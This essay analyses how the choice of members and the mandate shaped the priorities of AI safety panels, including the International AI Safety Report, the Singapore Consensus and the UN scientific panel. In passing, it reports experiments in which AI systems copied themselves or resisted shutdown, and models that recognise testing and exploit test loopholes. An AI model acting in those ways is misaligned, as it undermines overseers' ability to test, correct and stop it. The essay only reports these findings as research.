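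A group's starting opinions also affect its conclusions. Jury research suggests that a position with two-thirds support at the start usually becomes the verdict. Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. This shift is strongest when everyone starts on the same side, and a dissenting minority reduces it. Even if no one has learned anything new, a panel of like-minded people can therefore finish with a stronger view than any member held beforehand.

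Murphy and colleagues conclude from this research that organisers should choose people who are similar to define common ground, and people who differ to find out where the uncertainty lies. They also warn that choosing people because the organisers know them will look biased. They find that a panel's reliability drops quickly below about six members and improves only slowly above about 12. If that is right, a document with a hundred contributors is not much more reliable than one with a dozen, though the extra people may catch errors or make the result easier to accept.

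### Experts with financial ties

The EU bars staff of AI companies from its panel, and the UN asks them to disclose their interests. Both rules are based on the assumption that money affects judgement. In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of how often documents recommended drugs and medical devices when their writers or committee members had financial ties and when they had none. For guidelines, the relative risk was 1.26, which corresponds to those with financial ties recommending products 26% more often.

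| Type of document | Documents analysed | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but each confidence interval includes 1, so none alone rules out chance. The combined interval excludes 1, though Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that calculation in advance. A bigger problem is that 15 of the 21 studies risked comparing unlike things, such as documents on different drugs for different patients. A company with an excellent drug may both hire more advisers and deserve more recommendations.

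Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a version of the same review for doctors and patients, advises them to rely mainly on guidelines and reviews by people without financial ties. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* also advises readers to check for conflicts, but calls the size of their influence uncertain because the confidence interval for guidelines runs from 0.93 to 1.69. It cites an earlier review in which 45% of guidelines had a reported financial conflict and 32% of authors had undisclosed ones. If those figures are typical, some of the documents counted as independent in the comparison may not have been, which would make the measured difference too small.

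These results give moderate support to the campaigners who wanted every conflicted expert off the EU panel. Financial ties probably tilt recommendations, though the effect could be small. The gaps between specialties look bigger, since surgeons approved gallbladder removal more than twice as often as the mixed panel did. But the two kinds of study measure different things, and specialty is partly a financial interest, because surgeons earn their living from surgery. Only one study in the review isolated specialty. It found that guidelines with radiologists among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening (relative risk 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77), but it covered just 12 guidelines.

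### Glyphosate

Outside clinical medicine, two expert bodies can disagree for reasons that have little to do with who sits on them. Glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, is a well-known case. In March 2015, a group of 17 experts at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that it was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. All but one of the national experts who took part in EFSA's review agreed.

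Critics of each verdict blamed the people behind it. IARC's critics pointed to Christopher Portier, an invited specialist at its meeting, who had ties to an environmental campaign group and later worked as a consultant for law firms suing over glyphosate. EFSA's critics pointed to the German agency that prepared its draft, which drew heavily on a dossier from the manufacturers. Both complaints have some basis, but the two bodies were also assessing different things and were allowed to read different material.

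IARC and EFSA disagreed partly because IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at any dose, while EFSA asks whether people are exposed to enough of it to be harmed. This common explanation is incomplete, because EFSA's statement about cancer was also about the substance itself. The two agencies also assessed different materials. IARC looked at glyphosate and the commercial weedkillers that contain it, whereas EFSA's conclusion covered only glyphosate. Some of the evidence of DNA damage came from studies of the commercial products, which have other ingredients.

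IARC uses only publicly available studies, while EFSA also used unpublished animal tests that manufacturers had paid for. In interpreting some of the animal data, IARC's group gave weight to tumours becoming more common as the dose rose, while the German assessors at first mainly compared each dosed group with untreated animals. They later accepted that some of these trends existed, but thought other evidence outweighed them.

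Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's group, was also a researcher on a large American study of people who apply pesticides. The study had unpublished data showing no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer of most concern. In 2017 Reuters reported that Blair had testified in a lawsuit that these data would have made the "probably carcinogenic" verdict less likely. IARC's rules excluded the data because they were unpublished. Blair already knew about the results, so a better-informed chairman would not have helped, though a different rule on evidence might have.

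The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee later reviewed glyphosate twice, in 2017 from a German proposal and in 2022 from a proposal by four other countries. Both times it decided that the evidence did not justify classifying the substance as a carcinogen. New people working under similar rules reached the same answer, which also suggests that the rules largely determined the result. But most of these assessors come from national regulators and learned the same methods, so their shared background could explain the agreement too. Nobody has isolated the effect of membership by giving IARC's 17 experts the EU's files and criteria.

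### What carries over to AI panels

The Singapore Consensus resembles a panel of surgeons rating surgery, because technical safety researchers met to list the technical safety research that matters most. Their priorities may all be sound, but the medical studies suggest that they would rate them somewhat higher than lawyers, economists or security officials would with the same evidence. Replacing one safety researcher with another would probably change little. The studies also found that people dislike criteria that will apply to them, so company staff may well be more critical of a proposed safety test than the academics on the same panel. Company staff also know which tests don't work, so it is hard to tell whether their objections come from self-interest or expertise.

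The Singapore organisers chose sensibly by the rule about common ground, because similar people are good at finding what they can agree on. The rule suits the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel less well, because both are supposed to tell governments how much scientists disagree, which calls for people with different starting views. The UN's selectors chose people from many countries, but mostly computer scientists. Studies of medical panels found a clear effect of specialty but not of nationality. Nationality could matter more on an AI panel, though, because governments have very different stakes in AI, while doctors from different countries learn much the same medicine.

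The largest difference is that AI panels mostly edit a draft instead of voting. Only the EU panel has to vote on important decisions, when it considers a formal alert about a model, so a bloc with a bare majority could matter there much as it does in the invented example. The other panels have no median rating. A rater who gives a 9 affects a median no more than one who gives a 7, but a persistent commenter can get a sentence softened or removed, and whoever writes the first draft usually has even more influence.

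Kahan and colleagues could compare specialties because every doctor had rated the same list in private before the meeting and again after it. An AI panel that edits a shared text leaves behind only the finished document and perhaps a few acknowledgements, so outsiders can't tell from the document whether members' views differed by profession or whether the quieter ones gave way. Comparing successive editions of an AI report can't isolate the effect of membership either, because the editions, like the two glyphosate verdicts, also differ in scope and evidence.

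Researchers can also eventually test a medical panel's judgments independently, for example by running a trial of an operation that surgeons may overrate. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, and judging a list of research priorities would mean knowing what a different list would have achieved. Claims about what AI models will soon be able to do are easier to check, as OpenAI's o3 results showed soon after work on the 2025 International AI Safety Report ended.

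## Whether the choice of people changed the AI priorities

Without a controlled experiment like those on medical panels, the best available test of whether membership matters is to compare documents that different people wrote. But the panels also had different mandates, and AI changed a great deal between the earliest document, published in January 2025, and the latest, published in July 2026. A topic may therefore have appeared or disappeared because of the change in members, the mandate or events.

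### What the International AI Safety Report stopped covering

The 2025 edition, which the UK government published, has sections on 13 risks. The 2026 edition drops six of them, keeps seven and adds human autonomy, for a total of eight. The table gives the length of each part of the risk chapter, measured from its first page to the first page of the next part.

| Subject | Pages, 2025 | Pages, 2026 |
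|---|---|---|
| Malicious use (fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons) | 26 | 26 |
| Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Concentration of AI in a few countries and companies | 9 | 0 |
| Environment, privacy and copyright | 21 | 0 |
| Human autonomy | 0 | 7 |
| Open-weight models | 8 | Moved to another chapter |
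| Chapter opening | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 96 | 52 |

The figures are rough because the page layouts differ, but the pattern is clear. Coverage of malicious use went from about a quarter of the chapter to half without gaining a page. Coverage of loss of control shrank by two pages, but its share rose from about 10% to 15%. The new writers wrote no more about these dangers than the old team had. The shares grew because so much else was cut, so they don't show that the new writers were more worried about catastrophe.

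Bengio and colleagues list some of the dropped topics in a footnote, but not the two dropped sections on how few countries and companies develop advanced AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that the edition reviews wider impacts, including the concentration of power, but the edition has no section on that subject.

Bengio said the report concentrated on "emerging risks" because uncertainty is high at the frontier of AI, which makes careful analysis especially valuable there, and because other bodies, including the UN panel, would cover the rest. The report also cites governments' 2023 Bletchley declaration, which stressed risks at the frontier. But the declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it supports the wide scope of 2025 as well as the narrow one of 2026.

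The frontier rule doesn't settle every case either. AI's energy use grows partly because companies train and run ever larger models, so there is a reasonable case for including the environment. Fake sexual images stayed on the list even though people can make them without the newest models, using ones that anyone can download. Applying the rule to each topic took judgment, and another group could have kept a different set.

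### Whether the scope came before the writers

If Bengio decided the scope before choosing the new writers, the newcomers can't have caused the change. The opening pages of the 2026 edition list the team and explain the scope, but they don't give a date for either decision. They mention a planning phase from February to July 2025. An organiser usually needs at least an outline before appointing people to lead chapters, so the scope probably came first.

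Bengio's team could have allowed for the UN panel in its planning, although the order of events remains unproven. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, after the planning phase had ended, but governments had already agreed to set one up in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024.

The 2026 team's expertise also suggests that the cut in topics more likely caused some of the departures from the writing team than resulted from them. Several of the 2026 writers could have written a good section on bias. Usman Gohar had surveyed research on fairness in machine learning, Shalaleh Rismani had studied the social harms of algorithms, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had written about the ethics of both. Alondra Nelson was still a senior adviser. If the writers had simply covered what they knew, bias would have stayed in the report.

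People could still have influenced the priorities at an earlier stage. Bengio's "extensive consultation" could have reached mainly those who favoured a narrower report, and the edition doesn't list the people he consulted.

In February 2025, just as the report's planning phase began, the British government, which sponsored the report, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There is no sign that officials asked for the cut to the report, but most of the report's secretariat worked for the institute, which had just given up one of the same topics.

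The new section on human autonomy, which covers topics such as over-reliance on AI tools and companion chatbots, is the change most likely to have come from the newcomers. Cameron Jones studies how people respond to AI in conversation, and David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas had written about people gradually losing control to AI. But reports of chatbots harming vulnerable users also multiplied during 2025, so the returning writers might well have added the section on their own.

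### What the second Singapore meeting added

In 2025, Song and colleagues divided safety research into three parts: assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. They gave societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, one paragraph at the end of the part on control. In the 2026 text, Bengio and colleagues made it a fourth part, about six pages long.

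Much of the new part is older material that was moved. One of its three sections covers monitoring AI systems across society, which was in the part on control in 2025. Song and colleagues had also covered emergency response and ways to verify the identity of AI agents. The main change in 2026 was that existing topics became more prominent.

They attributed this to the year's incidents, which they said showed that preventing harm was not enough. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, estimated that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse had increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The increase was real, though it started from a very small number. New AI models had also increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went from 20 or 30 security fixes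 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Attackers could use the same models to find flaws before anyone fixes them.

The International AI Safety Report also added a section on societal resilience in February 2026, three months before the Singapore meeting. This is weaker evidence that events changed the priorities because the two groups overlapped. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng wrote for both, and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, took part in the Singapore meeting. The Singapore writers also used that report as a starting point.

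The growth in participants from nonprofits could also have contributed to the expanded text on resilience. Some of the new organisations, such as the HD Centre, which mediates in armed conflicts, and the Simon Institute, which works on international governance, would naturally care about how institutions respond to a crisis. But resilience was in the text before they joined, and the incidents gave everyone a reason to expand it, so the new participants are the weakest of the explanations.

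The choice of people had more effect on the companion report on agents, which relies on developers' input. Events explain why it covers agents. Companies released many more of them in 2025, and OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, according to Bengio and colleagues. A group without developers would probably have chosen the same subject but would have had fewer working practices to describe.

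The text also treats agents' poor reliability and security as a commercial problem as well as a danger, because they are holding back adoption. This sounds like the developers' view, but it could equally be the host's. Song and colleagues were already writing in 2025 about helping people to "embrace AI with confidence" and leaving "maximal space for innovation".

### Disagreement that disappeared

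A smaller change between the two Singapore editions deserves more attention. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that experts disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI. Quoting the International AI Safety Report, they wrote that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. To illustrate this range, however, they cited no sceptics, only the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which most of the planning committee had signed.

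The matching section in 2026 has no such passage. Bengio and colleagues still say that current systems aren't capable enough to cause a loss of control, and that assessing the risk depends more on prediction than on measurement. They also report "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace.

Researchers had published more experiments in the meantime, including some in which AI systems copied themselves or resisted being shut down. These experiments could justify stronger warnings, but they don't show that the sceptics had changed their minds. A committee with two or three well-known sceptics would probably have insisted on a sentence about them. The choice of people explains this omission better than the new experiments do, although an editor could have made the same cut to save space.

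### Priorities that came with their authors

Several ideas in the 2025 Singapore text come from papers whose authors helped to produce it.

| Idea in the Singapore text | Paper behind it | Authors who took part in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety topics on which rivals could cooperate | *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* | Saad Siddiqui, Robert Trager |
| AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees of safety | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, David Dalrymple |
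| An AI without goals of its own that blocks an agent's dangerous actions | *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Yoshua Bengio |
| Measuring how reliably weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones | *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* | Max Tegmark, Joshua Engels, Subhash Kantamneni |

Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were on the planning committee. The text also uses a diagram from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark. The diagram depicts the most dangerous systems as those that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

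None of this is improper. The people best qualified to write a research agenda tend to have written some of the leading papers, and any competent list would include some of these ideas. Song and colleagues also present them as options among many. But fairly few researchers work on mathematical guarantees, and three of the eight planners had publicly backed that approach. A committee of people who mainly test commercial models might have given it much less space.

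The first three ideas in the table were still in the 2026 text. All eight planners had stayed, including those behind these ideas, so comparing the two editions can't show which of the ideas would have survived without them.

One topic may have been dropped because a participant left. The 2025 text has a section on metrology, the science of measurement, and the need for precise, repeatable tests of AI risk. Agnès Delaborde of LNE, France's national measurement laboratory, contributed that year. Neither she nor the section appears in 2026. However, Elham Tabassi, who used to work at NIST, the American standards and measurement agency, joined in 2026, and that year's section on testing covers some of the same problems, such as poor documentation and results that other researchers can't reproduce. The writers may have merged two overlapping sections.

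### What the technical limit ruled out

The organisers limited both Singapore documents to technical research before any participant had spoken. That left out research on who should pay when an AI system causes harm, whether the law should require outside testing, and how fast companies should develop stronger models. Participants could argue informally that liability law would prevent more harm than any new test, but the idea was outside the scope of the draft.

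Song and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that technical solutions were necessary but not sufficient. Limiting the work to technical solutions was harder to defend by 2026, when Bengio and colleagues concluded that companies weren't always applying the safeguards they already had and proposed research into why. That question is about management and incentives, so an economist or a sociologist of organisations would be better placed to answer it than most of the participants.

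The 2026 edition also has a guide that sorts the research by policy area. The guide describes the science on child sexual abuse material as "comparatively mature" and says the main obstacles are getting companies to agree on standards and adopt them, and making safeguards that users can't easily remove. The experts thus thought more research was only part of what was needed in an area with some of the best-documented harm, but a list of research priorities can't include a recommendation that ministers put adoption first.

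Other work by some of the same people suggests how much the restriction on the Singapore Consensus's scope mattered. Bengio, Dawn Song and Mindermann also co-wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion, which had no such restriction. It proposed auditors inside frontier companies and a speed limit on AI capabilities. The Singapore Consensus could not have included these as priorities, whoever was on the committee.

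### What the UN panel wrote about

Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and co-led the UN panel with Maria Ressa, so comparing the two reports holds at least one important person constant. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out five months after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The UN report covers health, schools, farming, languages, human rights, children and democracy, as well as safety.

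Catastrophic risk is less prominent in it. The executive summary devotes one of its three paragraphs on risks to the possibility that rapidly improving AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and warns that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In the main text, loss of control is the first of nine points about AI agents and has no section of its own. It has eight pages in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

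The documents differ more on biological weapons. In the UN summary, biotechnology comes fifth in a list of six fields in which people might misuse AI, after fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity and disinformation. The International AI Safety Report devotes a seven-page section to biological and chemical risks. The Singapore text, dated July 2026 like the UN report, says that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". Bengio helped lead all three efforts, and the two July documents could draw on the same evidence.

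The UN panel's membership and its mandate could each explain the difference in priorities. The International AI Safety Report's writers included biosecurity specialists, while the UN panel had no obvious one. But the General Assembly had also asked the panel to assess opportunities and impacts as well as risks, for all UN member states. According to Mila, the co-chairs described the result as a common baseline for governments everywhere. A health minister in a country with few doctors may have more use for the passage on AI in clinics than for seven pages on pathogens.

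The economic chapter suggests that a panel's mandate matters more than its members' expertise in deciding which topics it covers. The UN panel had no obvious specialist in the labour market, yet its report has a chapter on jobs, wages and productivity. The chapter compares American figures, which show employment falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish figures that show almost no effect. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes the members as covering technology, applications, security and ethics. Most of them are computer scientists by training, but their report covers topics from smallholder farming to child safety.

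### Whether the UN took over the dropped topics

The UN panel did take over most of the six topics, as Bengio's team had expected, though unevenly.

The panel gave most space to the concentration of AI development. According to the United Nations, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Most of the supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few companies. The panel argues that countries without their own computing power or testing skills may get access to AI but lose control over its standards and safeguards.

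In the UN report, privacy and bias became parts of a section on human rights. The environment gets one of the six key points in the chapter on security, covering energy, water, greenhouse gases, scarce minerals and electronic waste. It had 11 pages in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Copyright has no section in the UN report, although the panel mentions that countries need clear law on using copyrighted material to train AI.

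The UN report is much shorter and only preliminary, so a later edition could fill these gaps. For now, neither body offers a replacement of similar depth for governments that relied on the International AI Safety Report's chapter on the environment.

### Members' marks on the UN text

The mandate explains the range of topics, but the way the report discusses them reflects the members' interests. Ressa said in her Nobel lecture that without trust there is no shared reality and no democracy. One of the eight findings about the evidence is that AI "can erode the shared reality". The panel also discusses the targeting of female journalists with fake pornography and AI's threat to news organisations' finances.

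Sonia Livingstone has studied children's lives online for decades. In another of the eight findings, the panel singles out children's rights. It covers AI toys, sexual images of real children that people have altered with AI, and the case of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after an intense relationship with a chatbot. A UN body would probably have covered human rights whoever was on it, but it could have given children only a sentence.

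The clearest case is the UN report's explanation of why chatbots make things up. *The Fiction Machine*, a 2025 article by Bernhard Schölkopf and Léon Bottou, argues that a language model learns ways of transforming sentences, such as replacing one person's name with another's. The new sentence is usually as fluent as the old one, but it may be false. The UN report reproduces a diagram from the article and explains the idea in three places. Other scientists would have explained the problem differently, so the report almost certainly includes this explanation because Schölkopf is a member of the panel.

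Bengio's influence is visible too. The UN report warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. The phrase also appears in both editions of the International AI Safety Report and both Singapore documents. Readers who see it in all five may think that five groups reached the idea separately.

The UN members had to report disagreements as well as consensus, and did so better in some chapters than in others. On the economy, they give forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages collapse. On agents, they write that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy, but they don't say how far experts disagree. The panel's disclaimer says members broadly agree with the findings but don't have to endorse every point,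 so readers can't tell who doubted which findings.

Events then changed the panel's emphasis, though its members stayed the same. The panel had given loss of control a few paragraphs in July, but made it the main subject of its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

### Specialists who never met

A survey avoids the group pressure that can affect panels, because respondents don't hear each other's views. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. They scored each area on importance and on tractability, meaning how likely more work on it was to succeed.

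Six of the ten highest-rated areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. The top area was predicting what future models will be able to do. All but one of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable. According to the survey, respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theoretical work.

Testing comes first in both the result and the Singapore documents, so it seems unlikely that the emphasis on testing came from group pressure at the meetings. The result fits less well with the attention the Singapore documents give to mathematical guarantees, a more theoretical topic, as one would expect if a few committee members had brought an interest in them to the meetings.

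But the survey can't show what people outside the field would have chosen. IAPS wrote the list of areas, and specialists in the subject rated them. IAPS staff belong to the same circle as the Singapore participants, and one, Karson Elmgren, took part in the 2026 meeting. Specialists in discrimination or labour law, rating their own list, would have produced a different ranking.

### Priorities that stayed

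Better testing is the most consistent priority across groups with different members. It is prominent in both editions of the Singapore Consensus, in the UN report and in the survey. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives a reason for this agreement, that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. All five panel documents also discuss keeping control of autonomous agents, preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks and limiting the misuse of open-weight models, though some cover these topics much more than others.

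Panels that included company employees still supported access for independent testers, even though companies stood to lose from it. The employees may have softened the wording. The United Nations panel, which included four employees of American technology firms, wrote that without independent assessment the public largely depends on the goodwill of developers. Both Singapore documents, whose participants included staff from frontier companies, call for secure ways for outsiders to examine companies' models.

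Bengio was involved in all five documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be. The survey is the best outside check available, and it supports the priority on testing more strongly than the other priorities.

Priorities outside this core varied more often with a panel's mandate than with its members. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment disappeared when Bengio's team narrowed the scope, and most came back in some form when the General Assembly asked for a broad assessment. The attention to mathematical guarantees and to AI without goals as a safeguard depended much more on particular people, as did the UN panel's explanation of why chatbots invent facts.

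The choice of members may affect AI priorities more than these documents can show, because most of the documents didn't require members to choose between priorities. Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus ranks its topics by importance, so a participant could get one added without anyone else losing theirs. The committee's make-up would probably have mattered far more if a government had asked the same people to divide a fixed budget between mathematical guarantees and tests of commercial models.
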